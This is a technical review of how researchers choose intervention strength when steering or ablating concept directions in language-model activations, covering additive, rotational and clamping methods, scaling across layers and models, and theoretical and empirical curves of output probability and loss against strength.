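# How intervention strength is chosen when steering or suppressing model representations

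## Steering, suppression and the strength setting

Activation steering changes what a neural network produces by altering its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Someone finds a direction among those numbers that goes with a concept, such as cheerfulness, then pushes the model's internal state along it to get more of the concept or removes that direction to get less. Either way, they have to choose a change large enough to affect the text but small enough not to wreck it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, observe that researchers have proposed many ways of picking the direction but understand considerably less about how far to move along it.

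### What happens inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat" as token 1777. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers learned in training, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

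Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, and the running total across layers is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer.

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

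p(z) = exp(y_z) / Σ exp(y_z′)

where y_z is the logit of token z and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities come out at 88% and 12%. Stretch the gap to 4 and they become 98% and 2%. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Because layers add to the residual stream, a vector added at a middle layer carries through to the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues split the effect of such an addition into the added vector itself and the changes it causes in later layers. Those changes depend on the rest of the network and on the prompt, which is one reason why nobody can determine the right strength from the vector alone.

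### Building a steering vector and adding it

Suppose the aim is cheerful text. Collect one set of texts in a cheerful tone and another in a gloomy tone. Run each text through the model, record the activations at one chosen layer, and average them over the tokens, so that each text yields a single vector. Call the mean over the cheerful texts μ₊ and the mean over the gloomy texts μ₋. The steering vector is the difference of means:

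v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as English grammar, mostly cancels in the subtraction. What remains is roughly the way from gloomy to cheerful. Then, while the model writes something new, add a multiple of that vector to its activations at the same layer:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation and α is the strength. Zero leaves the model alone, and a negative value pushes towards gloom.

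In an imaginary model whose activations have only two numbers, let μ₊ be (4, 5) and μ₋ be (1, 1), so that v is (3, 4). With α = 1, a new activation h of (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), which is close to the cheerful average. With α = 10, it becomes (32, 41), which is far from the average of either set, and the later layers receive a vector quite unlike the ones they received in training.

The choice of negative examples also affects what a steering vector represents. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 500 texts for each set, and drew the negatives either from the opposite concept or from whatever the model writes when given an empty prompt. Negatives from the opposite concept give a vector that runs from gloomy to cheerful, while those from an empty prompt give one that runs from ordinary to cheerful. To see what such vectors contain, they raised the strength to 200 and looked at the most likely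 next tokens. For "optimistic" these included "cheerful", "cherish" and "someday", but also "religious". A steering vector picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept in the texts.

### Removing a component and clamping a feature

Suppression often works by subtraction. Let s be a vector of length one pointing along the concept direction. The dot product h·s measures how much of the activation lies along s, and the operation

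h ← h − β(h·s)s

removes a share β of it. In the toy example s is (0.6, 0.8) and h·s is 2. With β = 1 the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing left along s. This full removal is directional ablation. With β = 0.5 half the component stays, and with β above 1 the component comes back with its sign reversed.

Removal and addition differ in ways that affect the choice of strength. Adding αv changes every activation by the same amount, whether or not the text is already cheerful. Removal subtracts an amount proportional to the activation's component along s, so it barely changes activations where that component is small. Removal also has a natural reference value, β = 1, which removes the whole component, while α has no equivalent.

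Clamping sets the concept to a fixed level. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and each feature has a value measuring how active it is in the current activation. If a feature with direction d has the value f, clamping it to a chosen value c amounts to

h ← h + (c − f)d

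Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value, so the size of the change depends on the feature's current value. Clamping to 6 raises a feature at 2 by 4 and leaves a feature already at 6 unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the idea to Bricken and colleagues in 2023, and its demonstration on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to Templeton and colleagues in 2024.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares adding a steering direction to the activation with methods that rotate the activation. The strength setting for rotation is either an angle or a target for how closely the activation should align with that direction.

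### Probes and the assumption of linear directions

Steering and suppression assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Much of the evidence for this comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and converts the result into a probability.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes to tell true answers from false ones in LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted one probe to each attention head (attention in each layer consists of several heads working in parallel). Many heads gave results no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then trained a second probe for the same head, with the constraint that its direction be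 at right angles to the first. It still beat chance. So the difference between true and false was not confined to one line, and anyone who removes a single direction may leave part of the concept readable. (Methods such as LEACE go after everything a linear classifier could use.)

The direction that best detects a concept is not always the best one for steering. Li and colleagues scored a model by multiplying the share of its answers that were truthful by the share that were informative. The unmodified model scored 30.5%. Steering along the probe's direction raised the score to 34.8%, and steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%, each at its best strength.

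These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Braun separates a weak version, that models encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong one, that they encode all or nearly all features this way. In support of the hypothesis, probes have repeatedly found single directions for features like sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing along those directions changes the model's behaviour. Counterexamples include small recurrent networks in which moving further out along a direction leads to a different class of thing instead of more of the same. Braun concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers but that the weak one holds often enough to be useful.

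The choice of strength depends most on the hypothesis's assumption that moving further along a direction produces more of the concept. If that assumption fails, increasing α does not reliably increase the intended effect. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) report that many behaviours resisted steering at every layer and strength they tried, and that for some concepts the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect. They find it plausible that non-linear representations explain some of these failures. Whatever the cause, a better choice of α would not have made those vectors work.

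### How the early methods set their strength

Steering has earlier precedents in image generation, where researchers shifted a model's internal state along a direction that corresponded to smiles. The language model methods that most later work builds on appeared in 2023.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They scaled this vector and added it while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In the example they show, the "Love" vector did not work without the subtraction. They chose the strength and the layer by simple grid search, and the strength was usually between 3 and 20. When they used a vector for talking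 about weddings at a strength of 100, the model produced broken sentences that kept repeating the word "wedding". They acknowledged that having to supply a strength and a layer makes the method less convenient than prompting, but found good values stable enough that users don't need to search again for each use.

Li and colleagues steered selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream, and measured α in standard deviations of the activations along the truthful direction. As they raised α, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell. They chose an α of 15 with 48 heads. Under a different split of the data, the best value for the same kind of direction was 20. They said they had no theoretical argument for the best value and advised users to find their own by trial and error, setting it higher if false answers worry them most. The right strength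 therefore depends partly on what the user wants, since a model can be perfectly truthful but uninformative by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presents addition, full removal and a conditional operation as basic operations. The conditional one pushes each activation further in whichever direction it already leans. The formulas omit the coefficients "for simplicity", but an appendix gives the values. One method runs each input twice under contrasting prompts and uses the difference as the vector. Its coefficient was 0.25, applied at every third layer over most of the model. Zou, Phan and colleagues chose this value by maximising the probability of truthful answers on a small set of examples that the model had generated itself.

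In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. Each pair held the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, and they averaged the differences in activations. They rescaled the vectors to a common length across behaviours, so that a multiplier of 1 made the same size of change to the activations for each. They tested every layer at multipliers of −1 and 1, fixed the best layer, and then tried other multipliers. They capped the range because both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger values made the text worse. They acknowledged that this order could favour the wrong layer, since different layers may need different strengths.

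The same steering multiplier had different effects on different behaviours. On Llama 2 13B Chat, raising the multiplier from −1 to 0 to 1 increased the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to oneself) from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the probabilities at the same settings were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so a multiplier of 1, which was ample for corrigibility, slightly reduced sycophancy when it was meant to increase it.

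The multipliers in these papers cannot be compared directly, because each scales a vector of a different length. They are also applied at different token positions. Turner and colleagues changed only a few positions, whereas Panickssery and colleagues changed every position after the prompt and suspected that this limited how strongly they could steer.

### A number left to tuning

*STR* (2026) describes a steering controller as a site in the model, a direction and a strength. Most researchers still choose the strength by trying values and keeping one that looks good. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the choice "largely heuristic", and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) notes that systematic guidance across types of behaviour remains limited. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) lists several exceptions, recent methods that scale the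 strength for each input or use a gate, a function of the input that determines whether to steer at all.

Not every reasonable strength seems to work. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) took four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, and for each chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three standard ability tests by more than a set number of percentage points. Raj then tested the chosen strengths, unchanged, on new questions. With a limit of one point, only 37.5% of the chosen non-zero strengths both kept their effect and stayed within the limit. Part of that is probably statistical, since the check required 95% confidence that the loss was under a point, which is hard to establish with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test. But when Raj relaxed the limit to three points, more than a quarter of the chosen strengths still failed.

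## What a strength value measures

A strength of 5 can change an activation a lot or very little, depending on the activation's length. If a concept direction s has length one, adding αs moves an activation by exactly α. Suppose an activation has length 10 and its component along s is 1. Its concept score, the cosine between the activation and s, is 1/10 = 0.10. With α = 5, the component along s grows to 6, while the length of the rest of the activation stays at √99, or about 9.95. The new length is √(36 + 99) ≈ 11.6, so the concept score rises to 6/11.6 ≈ 0.52.

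An activation of length 50 with a component of 5 also has a concept score of 0.10. But α = 5 raises its component to 10 and its length to about 50.7, so the score rises to just 0.20. Raising the score to 0.52 takes α = 25.

### Five measures of one change

The raw coefficient α is the number that goes into the code. It means little without the length of the vector it multiplies and the length of the activation. The relative size takes care of both:

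ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Here h′ is the activation after the intervention, and the double bars stand for length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) uses ρ to compare interventions that switch the language of a model's output. Three further measures describe the result: the concept score after steering, the angle between the old and new activations, and the change in length, ‖h′‖/‖h‖. Their values for the example are as follows.

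| | Length 10, α = 5 | Length 50, α = 5 | Length 50, α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size ρ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Concept score after steering | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Rotation angle | 25° | 6° | 25° |
| Change in length | +16% | +1.5% | +16% |

When the intervention is addition, ρ and the starting concept score c determine everything else:

‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²)

new concept score = (c + ρ) / √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²)

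The starting score varies from token to token, so even a well-scaled push affects tokens differently. With ρ = 0.5, an activation that starts at −0.3 ends at about 0.21 and gets slightly shorter, while one that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.70 and gets 28% longer.

Relative size also applies to interventions without an α. Removing the whole component along s gives a ρ equal to the absolute value of the starting score, which is 0.1 for either activation in the example. Rotating either activation to a score of 0.52 without changing its length gives a ρ of about 0.44.

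ρ doesn't measure whether the change points in a useful direction. Srivastav steered a small Qwen model from English towards Chinese, and 99.4% of the characters came out Chinese. A change of the same size in a random direction gave 2.7%. Srivastav also compared two ways of building the language direction at matched ρ. Using the main axis of variation that separated the languages produced the target language in 24.5% of cases, while contrastive activation addition produced it in 11.2%. The raw vectors had very different lengths, so a comparison at equal α would have mixed up the quality of the direction with the length of the vector.

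### Why strengths do not transfer between layers and models

Activation vectors usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the residual stream. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes this growth as exponential and cites it as a reason tuned coefficients are brittle. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) says that lengths also grow with model size, and that researchers usually report coefficients in raw units anyway.

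The number format of a model's weights can change how large a given α is relative to the model's activations. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, used a copy of Qwen with its weights compressed to four bits each. At layer 10, that copy's activations had an average length of about 430, compared with about 50 in uncompressed models. An α of 60 in the compressed Qwen therefore had the same relative size (ρ), about 0.14, as an α of 7 in an uncompressed model of the same design. In Llama the matching α was 2. An α of 60 in Qwen and an α of 2 in Llama had the same kind of effects, which is decent evidence that ρ is a better guide than α.

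How much a given α changes the activations also depends on the steering vector's length. A difference of means is longer when the two sets of texts produce more different activations, so Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length. Raj points out that rescaling doesn't make α comparable across layers or models, because activation lengths differ between them. Raj therefore also reports each strength relative to the typical activation length at the layer.

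The effects of vector length and activation length are easy to confuse. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steered with sparse autoencoder features and needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama but 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the feature vectors, which have length one in one model and varying lengths in the other. But its steering formula divides each vector by its length before scaling it, which should cancel that difference. Longer activations in Gemma seem a more likely explanation.

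One remedy is to build the activation's length into the intervention:

h ← h + α‖h‖s

With this scaling, ρ equals α by construction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push this way, using the length of each token's activation, and tests α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on three models.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that takes images as well as text, rejects this scale. At the layers it steered, the average activation length was 244 to 391, and the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. With activation length as the unit, an intervention at α = 1 would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the paper expects degenerate text at that strength. This is a good reason not to start at α = 1, but a weak objection to the unit. The same vectors at their natural length have a ρ of about 0.14, which is close to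 the final value in *Rule vs. Consequence*.

Steering with equal strength relative to activation length can still have different effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the force of a given coefficient scales with activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a two-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, and the text lost coherence. The paper attributes this to the harder push. But the push was no larger relative to the activations, so steering may disrupt the text more easily in layers this close to the output. Srivastav's results are consistent with this explanation, since strong enough steering failed in the late layers in all 20 combinations of model and steering direction that covered the full depth.

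### How many tokens get the push

The formulas so far describe one activation, but steering usually applies to many tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why steering works on some inputs and not others. In each of several set-ups, it sets the upper limit for α at the smallest value at which most outputs started to turn into nonsense, with responses capped at 32 tokens.

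| Steered tokens | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, prompt and output | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

An α of 20 is well under the limit when applied to only the last prompt token, but four times the limit when applied to the whole prompt. A reported strength is therefore close to useless without the token positions it applied to.

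Steering up to 32 output tokens had the same limit as steering a single prompt token, while steering the whole prompt had a limit at least ten times lower, so the dose is not simply α times the number of tokens. One likely reason is that steering the whole prompt distorts all the context the model starts from, whereas steering the output leaves the prompt intact. The limits are round numbers that Gao and colleagues picked by trial, so the difference between 50 and 80 probably matters little.

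### The case for rotating instead of adding

Addition changes an activation's direction and its length together. Several researchers argue that only the direction should change. Vu and Nguyen base their argument on normalisation: most current models rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step, usually with a formula called RMSNorm. Each step therefore works on the direction alone. (Length still has some influence, because the step adds its result to the activation as it was before rescaling, and a given addition turns a long vector less than a short one.)

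Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, works in a fixed plane. One axis is the concept direction, and the other captures how that direction shifts from layer to layer. The method rotates the part of each activation that lies in the plane to a chosen angle, without changing that part's length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They show that older operations are special cases of this rotation if one ignores length. Full removal puts the activation at 90° to the concept direction, and addition turns it by less than 180°.

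The angle in this method differs from the rotation angle in the table above because the method rotates only the part of the activation that lies in the plane. If that part has a fifth of the activation's length, rotating it by 180° gives a ρ of 0.4, and no setting can raise the concept score above 0.2. This limit may partly explain why the method does little damage to the text.

Vu and Nguyen tested an adaptive version of the method, which rotates only the activations already leaning towards the concept, on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested every 10° around the circle, using shortened versions of standard benchmarks with 100 questions each. Scores mostly stayed near those of the unsteered model, although Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy between 160° and 280°. When the method rotated every activation, models of 7 billion parameters and up still wrote coherent text, but the 3-billion-parameter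 models often produced nonsense over a wide range of angles, so keeping the activations' length fixed is evidently not enough to keep the text coherent.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole activation towards s instead of a part of it. If θ is the angle between h and s, and ĥ is h rescaled to length one, then

h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) s] / sin θ

The strength t is the fraction of the way to s, so 0 changes nothing and 1 aligns the activation completely with s. In the example, θ is 84°, and t = 0.3 gives a concept score of about 0.52.

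On TruthfulQA, the method raised the average multiple-choice score of Llama 3.1 8B from 38.2% to 53.2%, while the two additive methods raised it to 40.5% and 42.0%. For written answers, the combined score for being truthful and informative rose from 48.2% to 54.6%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the combined score rose from 74.4% to 77.8%, while both additive methods lowered it to about 68%. The method also has a gate that sets t separately for each token, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rotating.

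*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of rotating activations rather than adding to them. It replaced the rotation in a safety-steering method with a matched additive update, and the rotation handled harmful prompts better. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) argues that because activation lengths at a given layer cluster tightly, one can treat the activations as points on a sphere and restore their original length after steering.

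### The angle–norm study

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the assumptions behind rotation in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They compared six methods that differ in whether they keep each activation's length (its norm) and whether they bring every token to the same concept score.

| Method | Operation | Keeps length | Same score for every token |
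|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add αs | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | Add αs, then restore the length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Add αs, with α computed for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | Rotate to a target score | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Rotate by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical steering | Rotate to a target score, then multiply the length by k | No | Yes |

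Matched addition needs a formula for the α that takes an activation of length r from score c to a target score γ:

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For the activation of length 10 in the example, reaching a target of 0.5 requires an α of 4.7, reaching 0.7 requires 8.8, and reaching 0.9 requires 19.5. The required strength grows without limit as the target approaches 1.

Aparin and Gaintseva studied seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They built directions for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (from two different datasets), using 256 pairs of texts for each direction. They then steered every token at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

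Measured activation lengths support the idea that activations lie near a sphere for only some models. At the last prompt token, the standard deviation of activation length was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B.

To find out whether the direction or the length of the activations encodes the concepts, they trained three linear probes for each model and dataset: one on the full activations, one on activations rescaled to length one, and one on the length alone. Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. Probes on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give about 50%. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for instance, the three probes for one of the sentiment datasets reached 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. For these concepts, the advocates of rotation are right that the information is in the direction. This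 may not be true of everything people want to steer, because the concepts tested are all simple two-way contrasts.

Matched addition and spherical steering leave an activation pointing in the same direction, but only spherical steering keeps its original length. Although the two methods performed alike at low target scores, spherical steering did much more damage at high ones to the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) and often to its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

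Scaled spherical steering shows the effect of length most directly because k can vary while the direction stays fixed. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average change, in percentage points, on the task the steering was meant to improve.

| Target score | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Task, length kept | Task, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
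| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, the longest setting tried gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs, so the best value could well be higher.

Rotating an activation toward a concept at fixed length shrinks the rest of the activation. When an activation of length 10 rotates to a score of 0.7, the part at right angles to s falls from 9.95 to 7.1. Addition reaches the same score by leaving that part at 9.95 and increasing the activation's length to 13.9. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length acts as a kind of capacity, and that fitting a strong concept into the original length leaves too little room for what the model needs to write fluently. This remains a hypothesis. The extra length can't directly affect the next attention or feed-forward step, because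 that step rescales its input. Any effect has to come through the residual stream, where later additions change the direction of a longer vector less.

This is hard to reconcile with the results for ordinary addition and rescaled addition, which also differ only in length but performed almost identically, even at high average scores. The first token of the prompt may explain the discrepancy, because its activation is exceptionally long in Llama and Qwen models. A fixed α barely turns that activation, while a fixed target score turns it as far as any other token's.

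How the effect spreads over tokens also seems to matter. Rescaled addition and fixed-angle rotation both preserve the activation's length, and Aparin and Gaintseva tuned them to the same average concept score. Fixed-angle rotation still had much higher perplexity when the target score was high.

### Does strength need two parameters?

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that steering should have two settings, one for angle and one for length, instead of a single α. The geometry supports this, because an intervention that only adds or removes some of s, or rescales the result, keeps the activation in the plane of h and s, where locating a point takes two numbers. With a single α, angle and length change together in a way that depends on the token.

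The practical case for setting the length separately is weaker. Up to a target score of 0.3, changing the length by 10% or 20% hardly affected perplexity. It made a clear difference from 0.5 upwards, but perplexity there was at least six times normal, and task performance had improved by only about one point more than at 0.3. At 0.7, the extra length cut the damage almost in half but still left perplexity at more than 80 times normal. Someone who stays in the range where the model writes well can mostly choose a concept score and let the length follow. The study gives no rule for choosing k, and it tested only one layer per model.

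Two interventions that produce the same concept score and activation length may still differ in how much they harm the text. Aparin and Gaintseva held both values fixed and rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11°. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, and by up to 43% when the rotation followed directions in which activations naturally vary a lot. Methods that work in a fixed plane, such as Angular Steering, can cause this kind of rotation.

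## How a model's output responds as strength rises

The size of an intervention inside the model is a geometric quantity, but its effect on the text depends on how every later layer processes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) avoided this difficulty by replacing the transformer with a model simple enough to solve exactly, then checked whether real models respond in the same way.

### The simplified model and its premises

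The derivation has four premises:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and a context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept. In the paper's example the concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters.
- A token is more likely after a context that shares its concept. Its probability takes one value after all such contexts and a lower value after all others.
- The model has no layers. It stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Steering adds αv to the stored vector, where v is a difference of means.
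- The model has learned its training data perfectly, so its unsteered probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the first premise is unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words. The fourth premise is reasonable within the toy setting, where ordinary training reached a loss of 1.3318 and the lowest possible loss was 1.3317. The first two premises guarantee that the target concept's tokens, and no others, are more likely after the positive contexts than after the negative ones. Most of the results hold for any data with that property, including data that violates the two premises.

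Because the logits are a linear function of the stored vector, adding αv raises each token's logit by α times a fixed amount. That amount is the token's log-odds M, its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. The softmax exponentiates the logits, which gives

steered probability of z = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where p is the unsteered probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. All three of the main results come from this formula.

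### Three tokens at rising strength

Suppose the prompt is "The weather today is", the target concept is cheerfulness, and the vocabulary has three tokens. "Glorious" has a probability of 0.1 and an M of 2, "nice" has a probability of 0.2 and an M of 1, and "grey" has a probability of 0.7 and an M of −1. "Glorious" and "nice" belong to the target concept.

| α | "glorious" | "nice" | "grey" | Concept total | Average M | Extra loss |
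|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | <0.01 | >0.99 | 1.91 | 4.69 |

As α increases, steering towards cheerfulness first makes "nice" more likely, then less likely. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average M of the steered distribution, and falls once the average has passed it. The average always rises with α, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with higher M. It reaches 1, the M of "nice", at an α of about 0.88, where the probability of "nice" peaks at 0.36.

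Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token has a single peak of this kind, except those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak before tokens inside it, so over some range of α the unwanted tokens are already losing probability while several of the wanted ones still have a non-negligible probability. Where a token peaks depends on the prompt. If "glorious" had started at a probability of 0.01 and "grey" at 0.79, "nice" would have peaked at an α of about 1.69 instead of 0.88.

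The concept's total probability never falls. It follows an S-shaped curve from 0.30 towards 1, even while the probability of "nice" is falling, because "glorious" gains more than "nice" loses. On the log-odds scale, the slope of this curve equals the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. In the example, the slope starts at 2.3 and approaches 3, so the concept's log-odds rise in almost a straight line. Concepts whose tokens have the lowest M decline steadily. Under the theorem's formula, a concept with neither the highest nor the lowest M ends up with a probability of zero, although the paper's discussion describes it as returning to its unsteered value.

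The last column is the increase in cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For small α,

extra loss ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. Here it is 1.21, so the formula gives 0.15 at α = 0.5, compared with an exact value of 0.18. At α = 3 it gives 5.4, which is too high.

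The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest possible loss. Weak steering therefore raises the loss only slightly. At α = 0.1, the concept total rises by 5 percentage points and the loss by 0.006. At α = 0.5, the concept total rises by 29 points, nearly six times as much, but the increase in loss is 28 times as large. The formula also implies that a steering vector raises the loss more if it changes the odds of many likely tokens by very different amounts.

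### Very large strengths in a real transformer

As the steering strength α grows in the simplified model, the probability of "glorious" approaches 1 and the loss grows without limit. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise their activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a standard transformer steered at every token position.

After steering, the final activation is the original activation, plus αv, plus whatever the later layers add. Each later layer normalises its input, so its contribution stays within a fixed bound as α grows. When α is large enough, αv is much larger than the other two terms. The model then normalises the final activation, which removes its length and leaves only its direction, now close to that of v. The logits therefore approach a fixed set of values that depend on v and not on the prompt.

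The activation of length 10 from the previous section illustrates this if we ignore the later layers. Its concept score was 0.52 at α = 5 and would be 0.995 at α = 100, where almost nothing of the prompt's contribution remains. The model would then give nearly the same next-token probabilities after a recipe as after a legal contract. Because these probabilities approach fixed values as α rises, the cross-entropy levels off too. The final probabilities can be spread over several tokens rather than concentrated on one.

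### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, on twelve concepts including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. The predictions about cross-entropy were the most accurate. In every model, cross-entropy measured on a million tokens of web text formed a U around α = 0 and flattened out at large strengths.

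The token curves were tested on the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. But picking tokens by their probability at a huge α favours those close to the steering vector, so the test is weaker evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. When the final layer was steered, the tokens that came to dominate had extreme log-odds, as the theory predicts, but at intermediate layers they generally didn't. So at the layers people usually steer, the theory correctly predicts the shape of the curves but not which tokens dominate.

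The S-shaped concept curve held up least well, and the paper's appendix calls the prediction "partially verified (more often true than false)". For each strength they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. Any related word counted, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high point on this curve can be gibberish. Several things spoiled the S-shape:

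- Steering early layers gave erratic curves, and the tokens that dominated were less often related to the concept.
- Lying gave less clean curves than joy. At α = 200, the likeliest tokens for lying included "thieves" and "absurd", but also "truth".
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- At some strengths the likeliest token was a punctuation mark, so the concept briefly dropped out of the text.
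- The judge made mistakes. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of it.

A real change may also not show up in sampled text. If steering raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the token will almost certainly not appear in 32 completions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest this is one reason Park and colleagues found, in earlier experiments, that unrelated concepts stayed constant under steering.

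A further prediction is that the position of the S-curve depends on the context. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested something close to this by steering the same models as chatbots and as agents that call tools. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering to induce a behaviour reached half its effect at a strength of 33.0 in chat but 20.6 in the agent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did so at 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent. Comparing the two settings at a single strength can therefore be misleading. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering was ten times as effective in the agent as in chat at one strength, and slightly less effective at another.

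### Separating preference from utility

The probability of a concept in the output mixes two things, how much the model leans towards the concept and whether it is still doing the task. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure them separately. For each prompt they take a matched pair of answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

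preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose an unsteered model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Its preference is −0.69 and its utility is 2.20. After very strong steering, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.02. Preference has risen to 2.20, a ratio of nine to one in favour of the concept, but utility has fallen to −1.39 because 80% of the probability now goes to other outputs. The answer that steering was meant to promote has also become less likely, falling from 0.3 to 0.18.

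The split assumes that preference and competence are independent, so that a drop in competence hurts both answers equally. Utility also counts only the two chosen answers. This is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, but on open-ended ones a good answer in different words counts as a failure.

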